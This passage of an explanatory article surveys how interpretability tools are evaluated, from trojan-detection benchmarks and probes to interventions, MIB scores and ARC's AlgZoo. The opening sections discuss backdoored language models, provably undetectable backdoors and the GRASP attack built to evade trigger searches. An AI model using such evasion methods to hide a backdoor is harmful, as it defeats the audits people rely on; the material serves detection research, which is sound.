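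They expected the overlap to be lower in the poisoned network than in the clean one. It was lower in several layers, but the same difference appeared when they replaced the trigger with the harmless word "talkative" and when they compared ordinary passages with each other. The difference therefore had nothing to do with the trojan. These controls prevented a false conclusion, but a single trojan is still weak evidence about SAEs in general. A set of latents can be readable without including the feature an evaluator cares about.

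Probes did much better. For each trojan in the first 40 large language models of a set, the organizers took the average activation when the trojan was active and subtracted the average when it was not. If a new activation points in the resulting direction, the trojan is probably active. Using the best layer for each trojan, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. Performance usually leveled off after the fourth of 32 layers.

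The probe's average AUC was 0.998 when the target text had always come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. These results show that the information is present in the activations, and roughly where it is. But in both cases the organizers needed examples of the trigger to fit the probe, so someone who didn't know the trigger could not have used this method to find it.

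A third project, FEUD, tried to make recovered triggers easier for people to recognize. The tool synthesizes a trigger, has a model describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to make it look more like a natural picture. In the 2024 competition on Casper and colleagues' trojans, whose organizers developed FEUD, 92% of participants recognized the clownfish trigger from the tool's images and 85% recognized the fork.

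The same process can produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing. For the elephant-skin texture, FEUD produced a description of a plate of food with a banana, and only 5% of participants chose the right answer. The target class was ice cream, so the tool may have picked up features of the target instead of the trigger. If the planted trigger had been a pattern of static, moving the result toward natural images would have removed it. An evaluator should score the synthesized trigger before the image generator changes it, and test whether the final picture still produces the behavior.

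### Limits of planted triggers

Planted trojans are usually much more reliable than anything a network picks up by accident. For the TrojAI round on large language models, the organizers accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. They later took the four detectors with a perfect AUC in that round and tested them on 12 models with weaker trojans. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. On a round of question-answering networks, however, weaker trojans reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Evaluators can't predict how much weaker trojans will affect detection, so they should plant each trigger at several strengths.

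Test sets are often small. Bhasin and colleagues report that the test set for the language model round contained 12 models, six of them clean. A detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect AUC, so the perfect scores were unlikely to be luck. But six trojaned models can't represent the range of trojans that an attacker might choose.

Casper and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem, with 12 publicly known triggers in a single network. If a tool found nine of 12 triggers drawn at random from some larger population, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 91%. Narrowing this range would require more triggers, since surveying more people would only give a better estimate of how recognizable each result is.

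The trojans in language model benchmarks have also been unusually simple. In the TrojAI models, a fixed phrase leads to a fixed response. For example, one disclosed trigger is "It is produced in the liver", and the model responds with a football player's name. BAIT and the method of Bhasin and colleagues both depend on the model assigning a very high probability to each word in such a response. Other trojans make a model generally willing to give harmful answers, with no set wording, and Bhasin and colleagues say the search stage of their method would need significant changes to find these. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers can also be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, and a perfect score on fixed phrases would not refute that judgment.

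Attackers can also design a trojan to defeat the tools. One of the TrojAI teams found that gradient-based searches succeed partly because a trojaned network's output changes little when the trigger changes slightly, so a search only has to get close to the trigger. The team then built GRASP, an attack that evaded such searches by making the network more sensitive to the exact trigger.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Maloyan and colleagues note that published work had demonstrated this only for toy models, though they think it might be possible to extend it to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The proof means that even a tool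 with a perfect record on planted triggers can't certify that a network has no backdoors. Benchmarks can still be useful, since many real backdoors may be much cruder than the ones in the proof.

Even when a tool fully recovers the planted trigger and its target, the evaluator learns only that a certain input leads to a certain output. The evaluator chose the trigger and the target, but training determined how the network connects them, so there is no known mechanism to check the tool's explanation against. Testing that explanation requires intervening on the network or using networks built with a known internal mechanism.

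## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

An explanation of how a network works implies what will happen if someone changes part of it. Suppose a tool's developers say that one direction in a classifier's activations carries the evidence for "airplane". Removing that direction should make the network less likely to output "airplane". Copying its value from a photograph the network labels "airplane" into the activations for other photographs should make the network more likely to label those "airplane". An evaluator can check both predictions without naming the feature or knowing whether it responds to wings or to static.

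Swapping in activity from another input is a stricter test than removing part of the network, because the explanation has to predict the exact new output rather than just a drop in performance. An exact output is much harder to predict correctly by accident.

### Removing parts of the input

An obvious way to test an attribution tool is to blank out the pixels it ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. But a photograph full of gray holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove this confusion with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

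1. Use the attribution tool to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. A larger fall means a better ranking.
5. Repeat with five training runs for each share, from 10% to 90% of the pixels.

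As baselines, they used a random ranking and an edge detector.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on similarly altered images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from lost information. They also made an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 inputs were informative, and tested a ranking that was exactly backwards. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

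Three common attribution methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than the random ranking on all three photograph collections, whatever share of pixels was removed. Averaging each method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. Two variants did far better than random, one averaging the squared scores and the other taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain this, but noticed that the two variants tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A new network can often fill in scattered gaps from neighboring pixels, so the results may partly reflect the shape of the removed region.

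ROAR has a more serious problem when people can't see the feature. Suppose a classifier relies on faint static and a tool correctly ranks the pixels that carry it. A new network trained without those pixels can learn to recognize wings instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the tool scores poorly despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the tool explained, and that redundant inputs can hide an effect. They recommend removing several different fractions of the inputs, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant ones are gone. This doesn't help if the original network never used the wings. ROAR is a reasonable test of which inputs are informative about a task, but testing a claim about one trained network requires intervening on that network.

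### Switching off internal units

Ablation replaces the activity of some internal units with zeros, with their average, or with their activity on a different input. The necessity score described earlier measures how much performance this costs. Barez and colleagues pair it with the opposite test, which keeps the chosen units and replaces everything else:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance with all other units replaced}}{\text{performance of the intact network}}$$

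They also recommend a specificity score, which divides the effect on the chosen behavior by the total effect on that behavior and a set of others. If removing some latents lowered performance by 60 percentage points on closing brackets, 15 on spelling and 5 on arithmetic, specificity would be 60/80, or 0.75.

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behavior. One reason is redundancy. If two groups of units can each do a job alone, removing only one has no effect, so each appears unnecessary.

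Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, published a large ablation study in July 2026. They tested SAE latents that respond to one word and its variants. These latents are easy to read, and they come with a clear prediction: removing the latent for a word should make the language model less inclined to output that word. Wherever latent $i$ was active with strength $f_i$, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and recorded the change in the word's score, or logit, $z(t)$:

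$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \Delta = z_{\text{ablated}}(t) - z_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's direction in activation space. As a control, they removed other latents of the same SAE whose average activity was within a factor of two of this one's.

Across seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs, removing the single-word latents lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers. Some of this effect may arise because Cho and colleagues picked latents whose directions point toward the model's vector for a word, so subtracting one might lower that word's score almost automatically. They therefore ran another comparison, with latents equally well aligned with word vectors, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine settings.

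"Necessary" is still too strong a word for most of these latents. Nouns made up about half of the sample, and removing a noun's latent lowered its score by only 0.063 on average. If the other scores stay the same, this lowers the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The outcome also depends on who trained the SAE. Cho and colleagues read a provisional prediction from the layer where they removed the latent and checked whether the word's rank number at most doubled. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, the word stayed within that limit for 91% of latents from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. A result from one SAE therefore may not apply to another SAE for the same model.

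The effect of removing a latent also depends on its layer. On Gemma 2 2B, with one family of SAEs, the average change in the word's score grew from −0.020 for latents in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 for those in the last quarter. Removing early latents disturbed the following layers more than removing late ones did, so measuring only the final score would underrate the early latents.

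An evaluator can do the same subtraction with a latent nobody can label, but has no particular word whose probability to track. They can instead measure how much all the output probabilities change, as Sun and colleagues did when they found the entropy latents. This shows that the latent affects the output, but not what information it carries.

### Swapping activity between inputs

An interchange intervention tests what information a part carries. Suppose a network adds three digits, and a tool's developers say that one direction in its activations holds the sum of the first two. The evaluator runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 1, 6). They then run the base input again, but give the direction the value it had for the source. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, and $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ are the activations for the base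 and the source, the patched activations are

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_b + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The direction should now hold 4 + 1 = 5, while the rest of the activations still hold the base's third digit, 3. If the explanation is right, the network will output 8. It would output 6 if the direction had no effect, 9 if the direction held only the first digit, and 11 if it held the total.

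Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

$$\text{Interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = \text{algorithm}(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

where the arrow means that the evaluator has copied the network's direction, or the algorithm's variable, from the source.

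This score needs a baseline, because a wrong explanation sometimes predicts the right output. With random digits from 0 to 9, a direction with no effect would score 6.7%, because that is how often the first two digits of two inputs have the same sum. A direction that held only the first digit would score 10%, and so would swapping all the activations at once. When the output is yes or no, a useless direction can score about 50%.

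The evaluator needs a rule for computing the variable, but doesn't have to describe the variable in words. The rule could be as meaningless to people as "three times the first digit plus seven times the second, modulo 11". For the hidden static, it could be a program that returns whether a photograph contains the pattern. If a tool finds a latent and nobody can state what determines its value, the evaluator has no algorithm to compare with and has to fall back on ablation.

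Perfect interchange accuracy does not establish that a network calculates an intermediate value as a separate step. A network could store the three digits separately and add them all in its last step, without ever computing the sum of the first two. Some direction would still hold that sum, because adding two stored numbers amounts to reading the activations along a diagonal. Swapping the value on that diagonal would give 8, as the explanation predicts, but this would show only that the direction carries the sum.

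Usually nobody knows the direction in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training. DAS rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed. The evaluator then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Because the training relies on the algorithm's predictions, DAS can't discover a variable that nobody has specified.

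### Causal scrubbing

While an interchange intervention usually tests one variable, causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation by randomizing everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues describe it as replacing activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, then checking whether the network still behaves the same way.

According to the explanation in the three-digit example, one direction depends only on the sum of the first two digits, and the rest of the activations matter only because they hold the third digit. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the evaluator takes the direction's value from a random input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 7), and the rest of the activations from a random input whose third digit is 3, such as (8, 5, 3). If the explanation is right, the network should still output 6.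 The evaluator repeats this for many inputs and reports how much of the original performance remains. If the network also relies on other information, such as whether the first digit is even, scrubbing will usually destroy that information and performance will fall.

Scrubbing doesn't penalize an explanation for being uninformative. The claim that "every activation depends on the entire input" passes because it allows the evaluator to swap activations only between identical inputs, which changes nothing. Evaluators should therefore also report how much randomization the explanation allows. Average performance alone can also hide a mismatch between the explanation and the network, because scrubbing may improve performance on some inputs and worsen it on others. As with interchange interventions, the features don't need names as long as a program can decide which inputs count as equivalent.

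### Networks with a known mechanism

These tests can reject a bad explanation, but they can't confirm that a tool has found the correct mechanism in an ordinary network, because nobody knows what that mechanism is, and planting a trigger doesn't reveal it.

Knowing which inputs determine the labels is not enough to test an explanation either, because the network may rely on other inputs. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) made five kinds of artificial dataset, four of which had labels determined by two to six inputs, and added as many as about 2,000 random decoys. In one dataset, a point belonged to the positive class if its first two coordinates fell on a ring. Averaged over different numbers of decoys, the attribution methods placed only 24% to 27% of the relevant inputs at the top of their rankings, while a random forest,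 a model made of many decision trees, got 100%. But with more than 32 inputs, the neural networks classified new points little better than chance, so they had not learned the ring. An attribution tool that correctly described such a network would have pointed to decoys. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that a method will rank irrelevant inputs highly if the network relies on them.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by building the mechanism directly. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short program in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The evaluator therefore knows where each variable of the program is stored and which components use it, and can check whether a tool finds them. But compiled weights don't look much like those produced by ordinary training, so a tool that succeeds on them might fail on an ordinarily trained network.

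InterpBench is a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. It trains transformers by gradient descent, with a penalty when an interchange intervention gives a different output from the chosen program and another when components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic than compiled ones, but the mechanism is known only to the extent that this training succeeded. Because the training uses interchange interventions, the benchmark may favor tools that search with similar interventions.

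People write the programs for both kinds of network, so the variables are usually easy to understand, but they don't have to be. An evaluator could compile the "modulo 11" rule from earlier and check whether a tool finds the component that computes it. This would test the tool on a feature with a known location and no ordinary meaning.

For SAEs, evaluators can generate artificial activations from a list of known directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 random ones. This tests whether an SAE recovers the right directions, but not whether its latents have the right effects, because no network processes the activations further. The result applies to a real model only if that model, like the artificial data, combines its features by adding directions.

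*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that most of these benchmarks check whether a tool has located the right components, and few check whether it correctly explains what those components do. It proposes a benchmark for such explanations, built on InterpBench.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest shared test of this kind. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four types of task. One is indirect object identification, where a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. Every input has a fixed counterfactual, a changed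 version that supplies the replacement activations. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

One track covers circuits. A tool ranks the connections between a model's components, and the evaluator keeps the top-ranked share $k$ and replaces the rest. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the counterfactual's answer. The faithfulness of the circuit $C_k$ is

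$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues compute two scores over circuits of different sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

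CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, and 0 is best. A circuit can outperform the model it came from. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a CPR of 2.43 for one method on GPT-2, meaning its circuits favored the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, on average. Leaving out the components that favor wrong answers raises CPR but makes the explanation less faithful, so CMD is the better score for most purposes here.

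Arad and colleagues organized a public contest on MIB later in 2025. The table below compares some of the original methods with one contest entry. It also includes results for a small model, trained in the style of InterpBench, whose true circuit Mueller and colleagues knew. For that model, the score is the AUC for ranking the circuit's connections above the others.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen 2.5, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | AUC, known circuit |
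|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activity as replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activity as replacement | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid ensemble (contest entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, which is much faster than trying every replacement. The EAP-IG versions average the gradients over several steps between the original and the counterfactual. The hybrid entry averages the scores of four methods.

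These methods are much better than a random ranking, but their order in the last column differs from their order in the others. EAP-IG-inputs closely matches the behavior of the ordinary models, yet it has the lowest AUC of the four attribution methods on the known circuit. EAP with average activity does much worse on behavior but recovers more of the true connections. The known circuit comes from a single small model, so the exact order may not mean much. Still, different sets of connections can produce the same outputs, so a low CMD doesn't prove that a tool has found the right ones.

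CMD is also not very sensitive to how a method performs on very small circuits, because circuits with at most 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range of $k$. A method could recover nothing until it had included 2% of the connections and still score about 0.02.

No entry in the contest was best on every model and task. One that filters out connections with unstable effects scored 0.01 on the indirect-object task with Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, worse than the 0.09 from a basic version of EAP. Another, which scores whole paths through the network, got 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen on the same task. Researchers have continued to use the benchmark to check new methods, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which notes that the components of MIB's circuits are much larger than individual neurons.

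The other track gives tools a variable and asks them to find it in the activations. The score is interchange accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, from Arad and colleagues:

| What the evaluator swaps | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Carried 1 in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations at one position | 77% | 35% | 53% |
| Selected neurons | 86% | 47% | 68% |
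| Selected SAE latents | 80% | 38% | 64% |
| Directions found by DAS | 94% | 54% | 75% |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | – | 53% | 84% |
| DAS with a small neural network | 95% | – | 83% |

One of Mueller and colleagues' main findings is that SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. This is fairly strong evidence that SAE latents are not generally the right units for controlling a known variable. Like the earlier probing results, it is much weaker evidence about whether they help discover unknown variables.

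On addition, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of only 65%, even at the best layer. The tool may have missed the direction that holds the carried 1, or the model may not add by carrying. Low interchange accuracy doesn't show whether the tool failed or the proposed algorithm is wrong, and this ambiguity will be common if networks compute things in ways that people haven't thought of.

### Activity the network never meets

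An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual activity to zeros or noise because each component then takes only values it would have for some real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this precaution isn't enough, because normal values can form an abnormal combination.

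In their simplest case, the activations for one class fill a disk of radius $r$ in two dimensions. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center and so outside the disk. The same thing eventually happens with nearly any shape except a box lined up with the axes. The adding network that stores its digits separately has this problem too. Swapping a sum of 4 into the input (1, 2, 3) would leave it with stored digits of 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which don't correspond to any input.

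Grant and colleagues found the same effect in language models with three common methods, including SAE reconstruction and a version of DAS. The altered activations were farther from the ordinary ones than ordinary ones were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate earlier results. If the next layer's weights $W$ map a change $\mathbf{v}$ to zero, then $W(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}) = W\mathbf{h}$, and the change can't affect that layer's output.

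Other changes are more dangerous. An unusual state may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and this may happen to produce the predicted output. The evaluator would then confirm an explanation of something the network doesn't normally do. An unusual state may also alter the network's behavior in situations the evaluator didn't test. This worry seems realistic, because a tiny but unusual change to a photograph can completely alter a network's output.

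Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training the mapping to keep patched activations close to ordinary ones. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the discrepancy between the two without lowering interchange accuracy. A modified version also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. They call the method a first step. Evaluators who don't use the penalty can at least measure how far their interventions push activations from the normal range, and be suspicious of successes that fall far outside it.

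### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS with a plain rotation assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Some networks evidently store information in more complicated ways, which a more flexible mapping, such as another neural network, could capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task.

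Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

The three-digit example shows roughly why the result holds. If every input produces unique activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activations and compute the sum of the first two digits itself. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the network output 8. Interchange accuracy is then perfect even though the mapping did the addition.

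Sutter and colleagues found that mappings can learn to do this in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. It was also high on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In another test, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, a flexible mapping gave an interchange accuracy above 80% with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

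One reply is that the proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists. Finding it may require memorizing the network's response to every input, and such a mapping should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues partly confirmed this, finding low interchange accuracy when training and testing used different names. But their mappings generalized to new sentences with names seen in training, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure.

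Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. The theorem doesn't cover these, and on the 410-million-parameter model their accuracy rose during training along with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this persuasive but can't justify it formally. A linear mapping sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so the mapping may have learned part of the answer. The restriction can also miss features that the network doesn't store linearly, but loosening it may produce false ones. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

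The dilemma already affects how to read the MIB results. The two non-linear entries improved on DAS by 8 or 9 percentage points for continents and 12 for countries on Llama. Arad and colleagues warn that such mappings may locate variables that aren't in the model, and ask for further controls. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

### Controls for a false success

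Evaluators can detect most of these problems by repeating the test in conditions where it ought to fail.

| Control | Result that should cause doubt |
|---|---|
| Swap or remove random directions, or the same number of random components | They do nearly as well as the ones the tool found. |
| Train the same mapping on a network with random weights | Interchange accuracy is still high. |
| Repeat with simpler mappings | Only a very flexible mapping succeeds. |
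| Test on names, digits or objects that the mapping has not seen | Interchange accuracy falls sharply. |
| Compare with the network's own accuracy on the task | The patched network does better than the intact one. |
| Fit a different algorithm with the same inputs and outputs | It scores just as well. |

The random-weight control is the most important one for flexible mappings, and the difference it reveals between trained and random networks is more informative than a single score. In the experiments on the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping succeeded throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Mappings with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Success with the eight-layer mapping is therefore not evidence of what training produced, but the improvement of the simpler mappings probably does reflect something the model learned. Label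 scores can also be high on random transformers, so in both cases the evaluator has to run the control to find out whether a score reflects training.

Fitting another algorithm would reveal that the adding network stores its digits separately, whereas a comparison with random weights would not, because the trained network has learned to add. If a different direction passes the test for the sum of the first and third digits, and another passes for the second and third, the evaluator has no reason to say that the network begins by adding the first two. The test still shows that the network uses all three digits and that their contributions can be changed independently, which may be all an engineer needs to know.

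## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the network's behavior

Interchange interventions can test an explanation only if someone has proposed an algorithm to compare the network with. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, proposes a test that doesn't require the explanation to name any features. A program must be able to use the explanation to work out the network's performance from its weights, and the evaluator checks the result.

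The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines explaining a trained network as producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, though most of its examples use accuracy, a closely related measure. A mechanistic estimate follows deductively from the network's structure, whereas sampling runs the network on random inputs and assumes it behaves similarly on the rest.

A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten positions, anyone can estimate its accuracy as 10% without looking at the weights. The center therefore judges estimates using two scores.

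### Error and surprise

The simpler score is the estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation, with random sampling as the baseline. If a network's true accuracy is $p$ and an evaluator runs it on $N$ random inputs, the share it gets right has an expected squared error of

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

A mechanistic estimate is competitive if its squared error is no larger than the error sampling would achieve with the same computation. The comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the explanation.

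The other score, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence remains once the explanation is on the table. An outcome with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of surprise, so a yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. The total is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Every surprising result from a check in the explanation adds to the explanation's own surprise. The remaining surprise is high if someone who accepted the explanation would still not expect the network's actual accuracy.

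The center says it fully understands a network when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Training is a search, and picking one candidate out of $2^{40}$ takes 40 bits. This rule prevents an explanation from succeeding by brute force. A list of the network's answers to every possible input would predict its accuracy perfectly, but the list would contain far more surprising facts than training could have put into the weights.

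### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on small algorithmic tasks. The family that the center has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. After reading each number $x_t$, the network updates a list of hidden values $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

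ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the network reads the last number, a third matrix, $W^{oh}$, turns the hidden values into one score per position, and the network outputs the position with the highest score. The smallest network in the family has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

The center's analysis also led to a hand-built version that always gets the right answer, and it shows how the mechanism works. After both numbers, its hidden values are

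$$\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\; \text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)\big)$$

One unit holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the units hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position.

Training found weights that do nearly the same thing. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the second position minus the score of the first. It should be positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_1 > x_0$. Because the network only multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero, rays from the origin divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and within each region

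$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0$$

In four of these regions, only one hidden unit is active at the end, and the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. The other two regions contain the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer changes. The network switches its answer exactly on the diagonal only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal. In the trained network, they match to within about 1 part in 2,048.

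The network therefore switches along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. The angle between that line and the diagonal is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, or 1/2,048 in total. The inputs come from a normal distribution and are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle's share of a full turn:

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

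This is very close to the measured rate. An evaluator who ran the network 13,000 times would expect one mistake but have a 37% chance of seeing none. The center says that sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this closely, while the calculation takes a few operations.

The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size
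- 4 bits for checking which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four regions away from the diagonal
- 22 bits for the near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each, because a match to within 1 part in $2^{11}$ would be that unlikely by chance

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is essentially exact. The center thinks training plausibly used about this much optimization, since it probably had to push together the coefficients near the diagonal. The center therefore regards the network as fully understood.

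These counts are rough. In each of the four outer regions, whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger depends only on whether one weight in $W^{hh}$ exceeds 1. The 14 bits already include that information, so a stricter count would be 36 bits. Counting one bit for a sign also assumes that both signs were equally likely beforehand, and the 40 bits of optimization are only a plausible guess. Squared error is much easier to use as a benchmark, and the center has increasingly focused on it.

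The region-by-region method doesn't extend to much deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Checking every region would soon take more computation than sampling, and describing them all would take more bits than the weights contain.

### A network with 432 parameters

The table compares the three networks that the center describes in detail.

| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate | Fully understood? |
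|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | No |

For the 32-parameter network, the center used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region. For the largest of the three, it looked for recognizable features in the hidden units and found several.

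Unit 2 holds approximately the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 5, 4, the two units hold (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Units 6, 7 and 1 build on these values. Unit 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far, and units 6 and 1 make the same comparison but each leave out one recent number. Using this idea, the center hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The network is 99% accurate.

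Five of the 16 units have short mathematical descriptions, which an evaluator could test by swapping activity between inputs. This would be a success by the standards of many interpretability studies, but the descriptions don't yet give a good estimate of how often the network is right. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that are hard to analyze in the same way, and the center has not matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. Its descriptions are also approximate, and it has not tracked how the errors build up.

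Sampling does this easily. With an accuracy of 95.3%, the standard error after 10,000 runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so the whole sample needs under 30 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A mechanistic method would have to get equally close with the same amount of arithmetic.

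In January 2026 the center challenged other researchers to find such a method. A method that always outputs a fixed number, such as "95.3%", would not count. To rule this out, the center suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. Retraining the network from different random starting points would be better but would take more computation.

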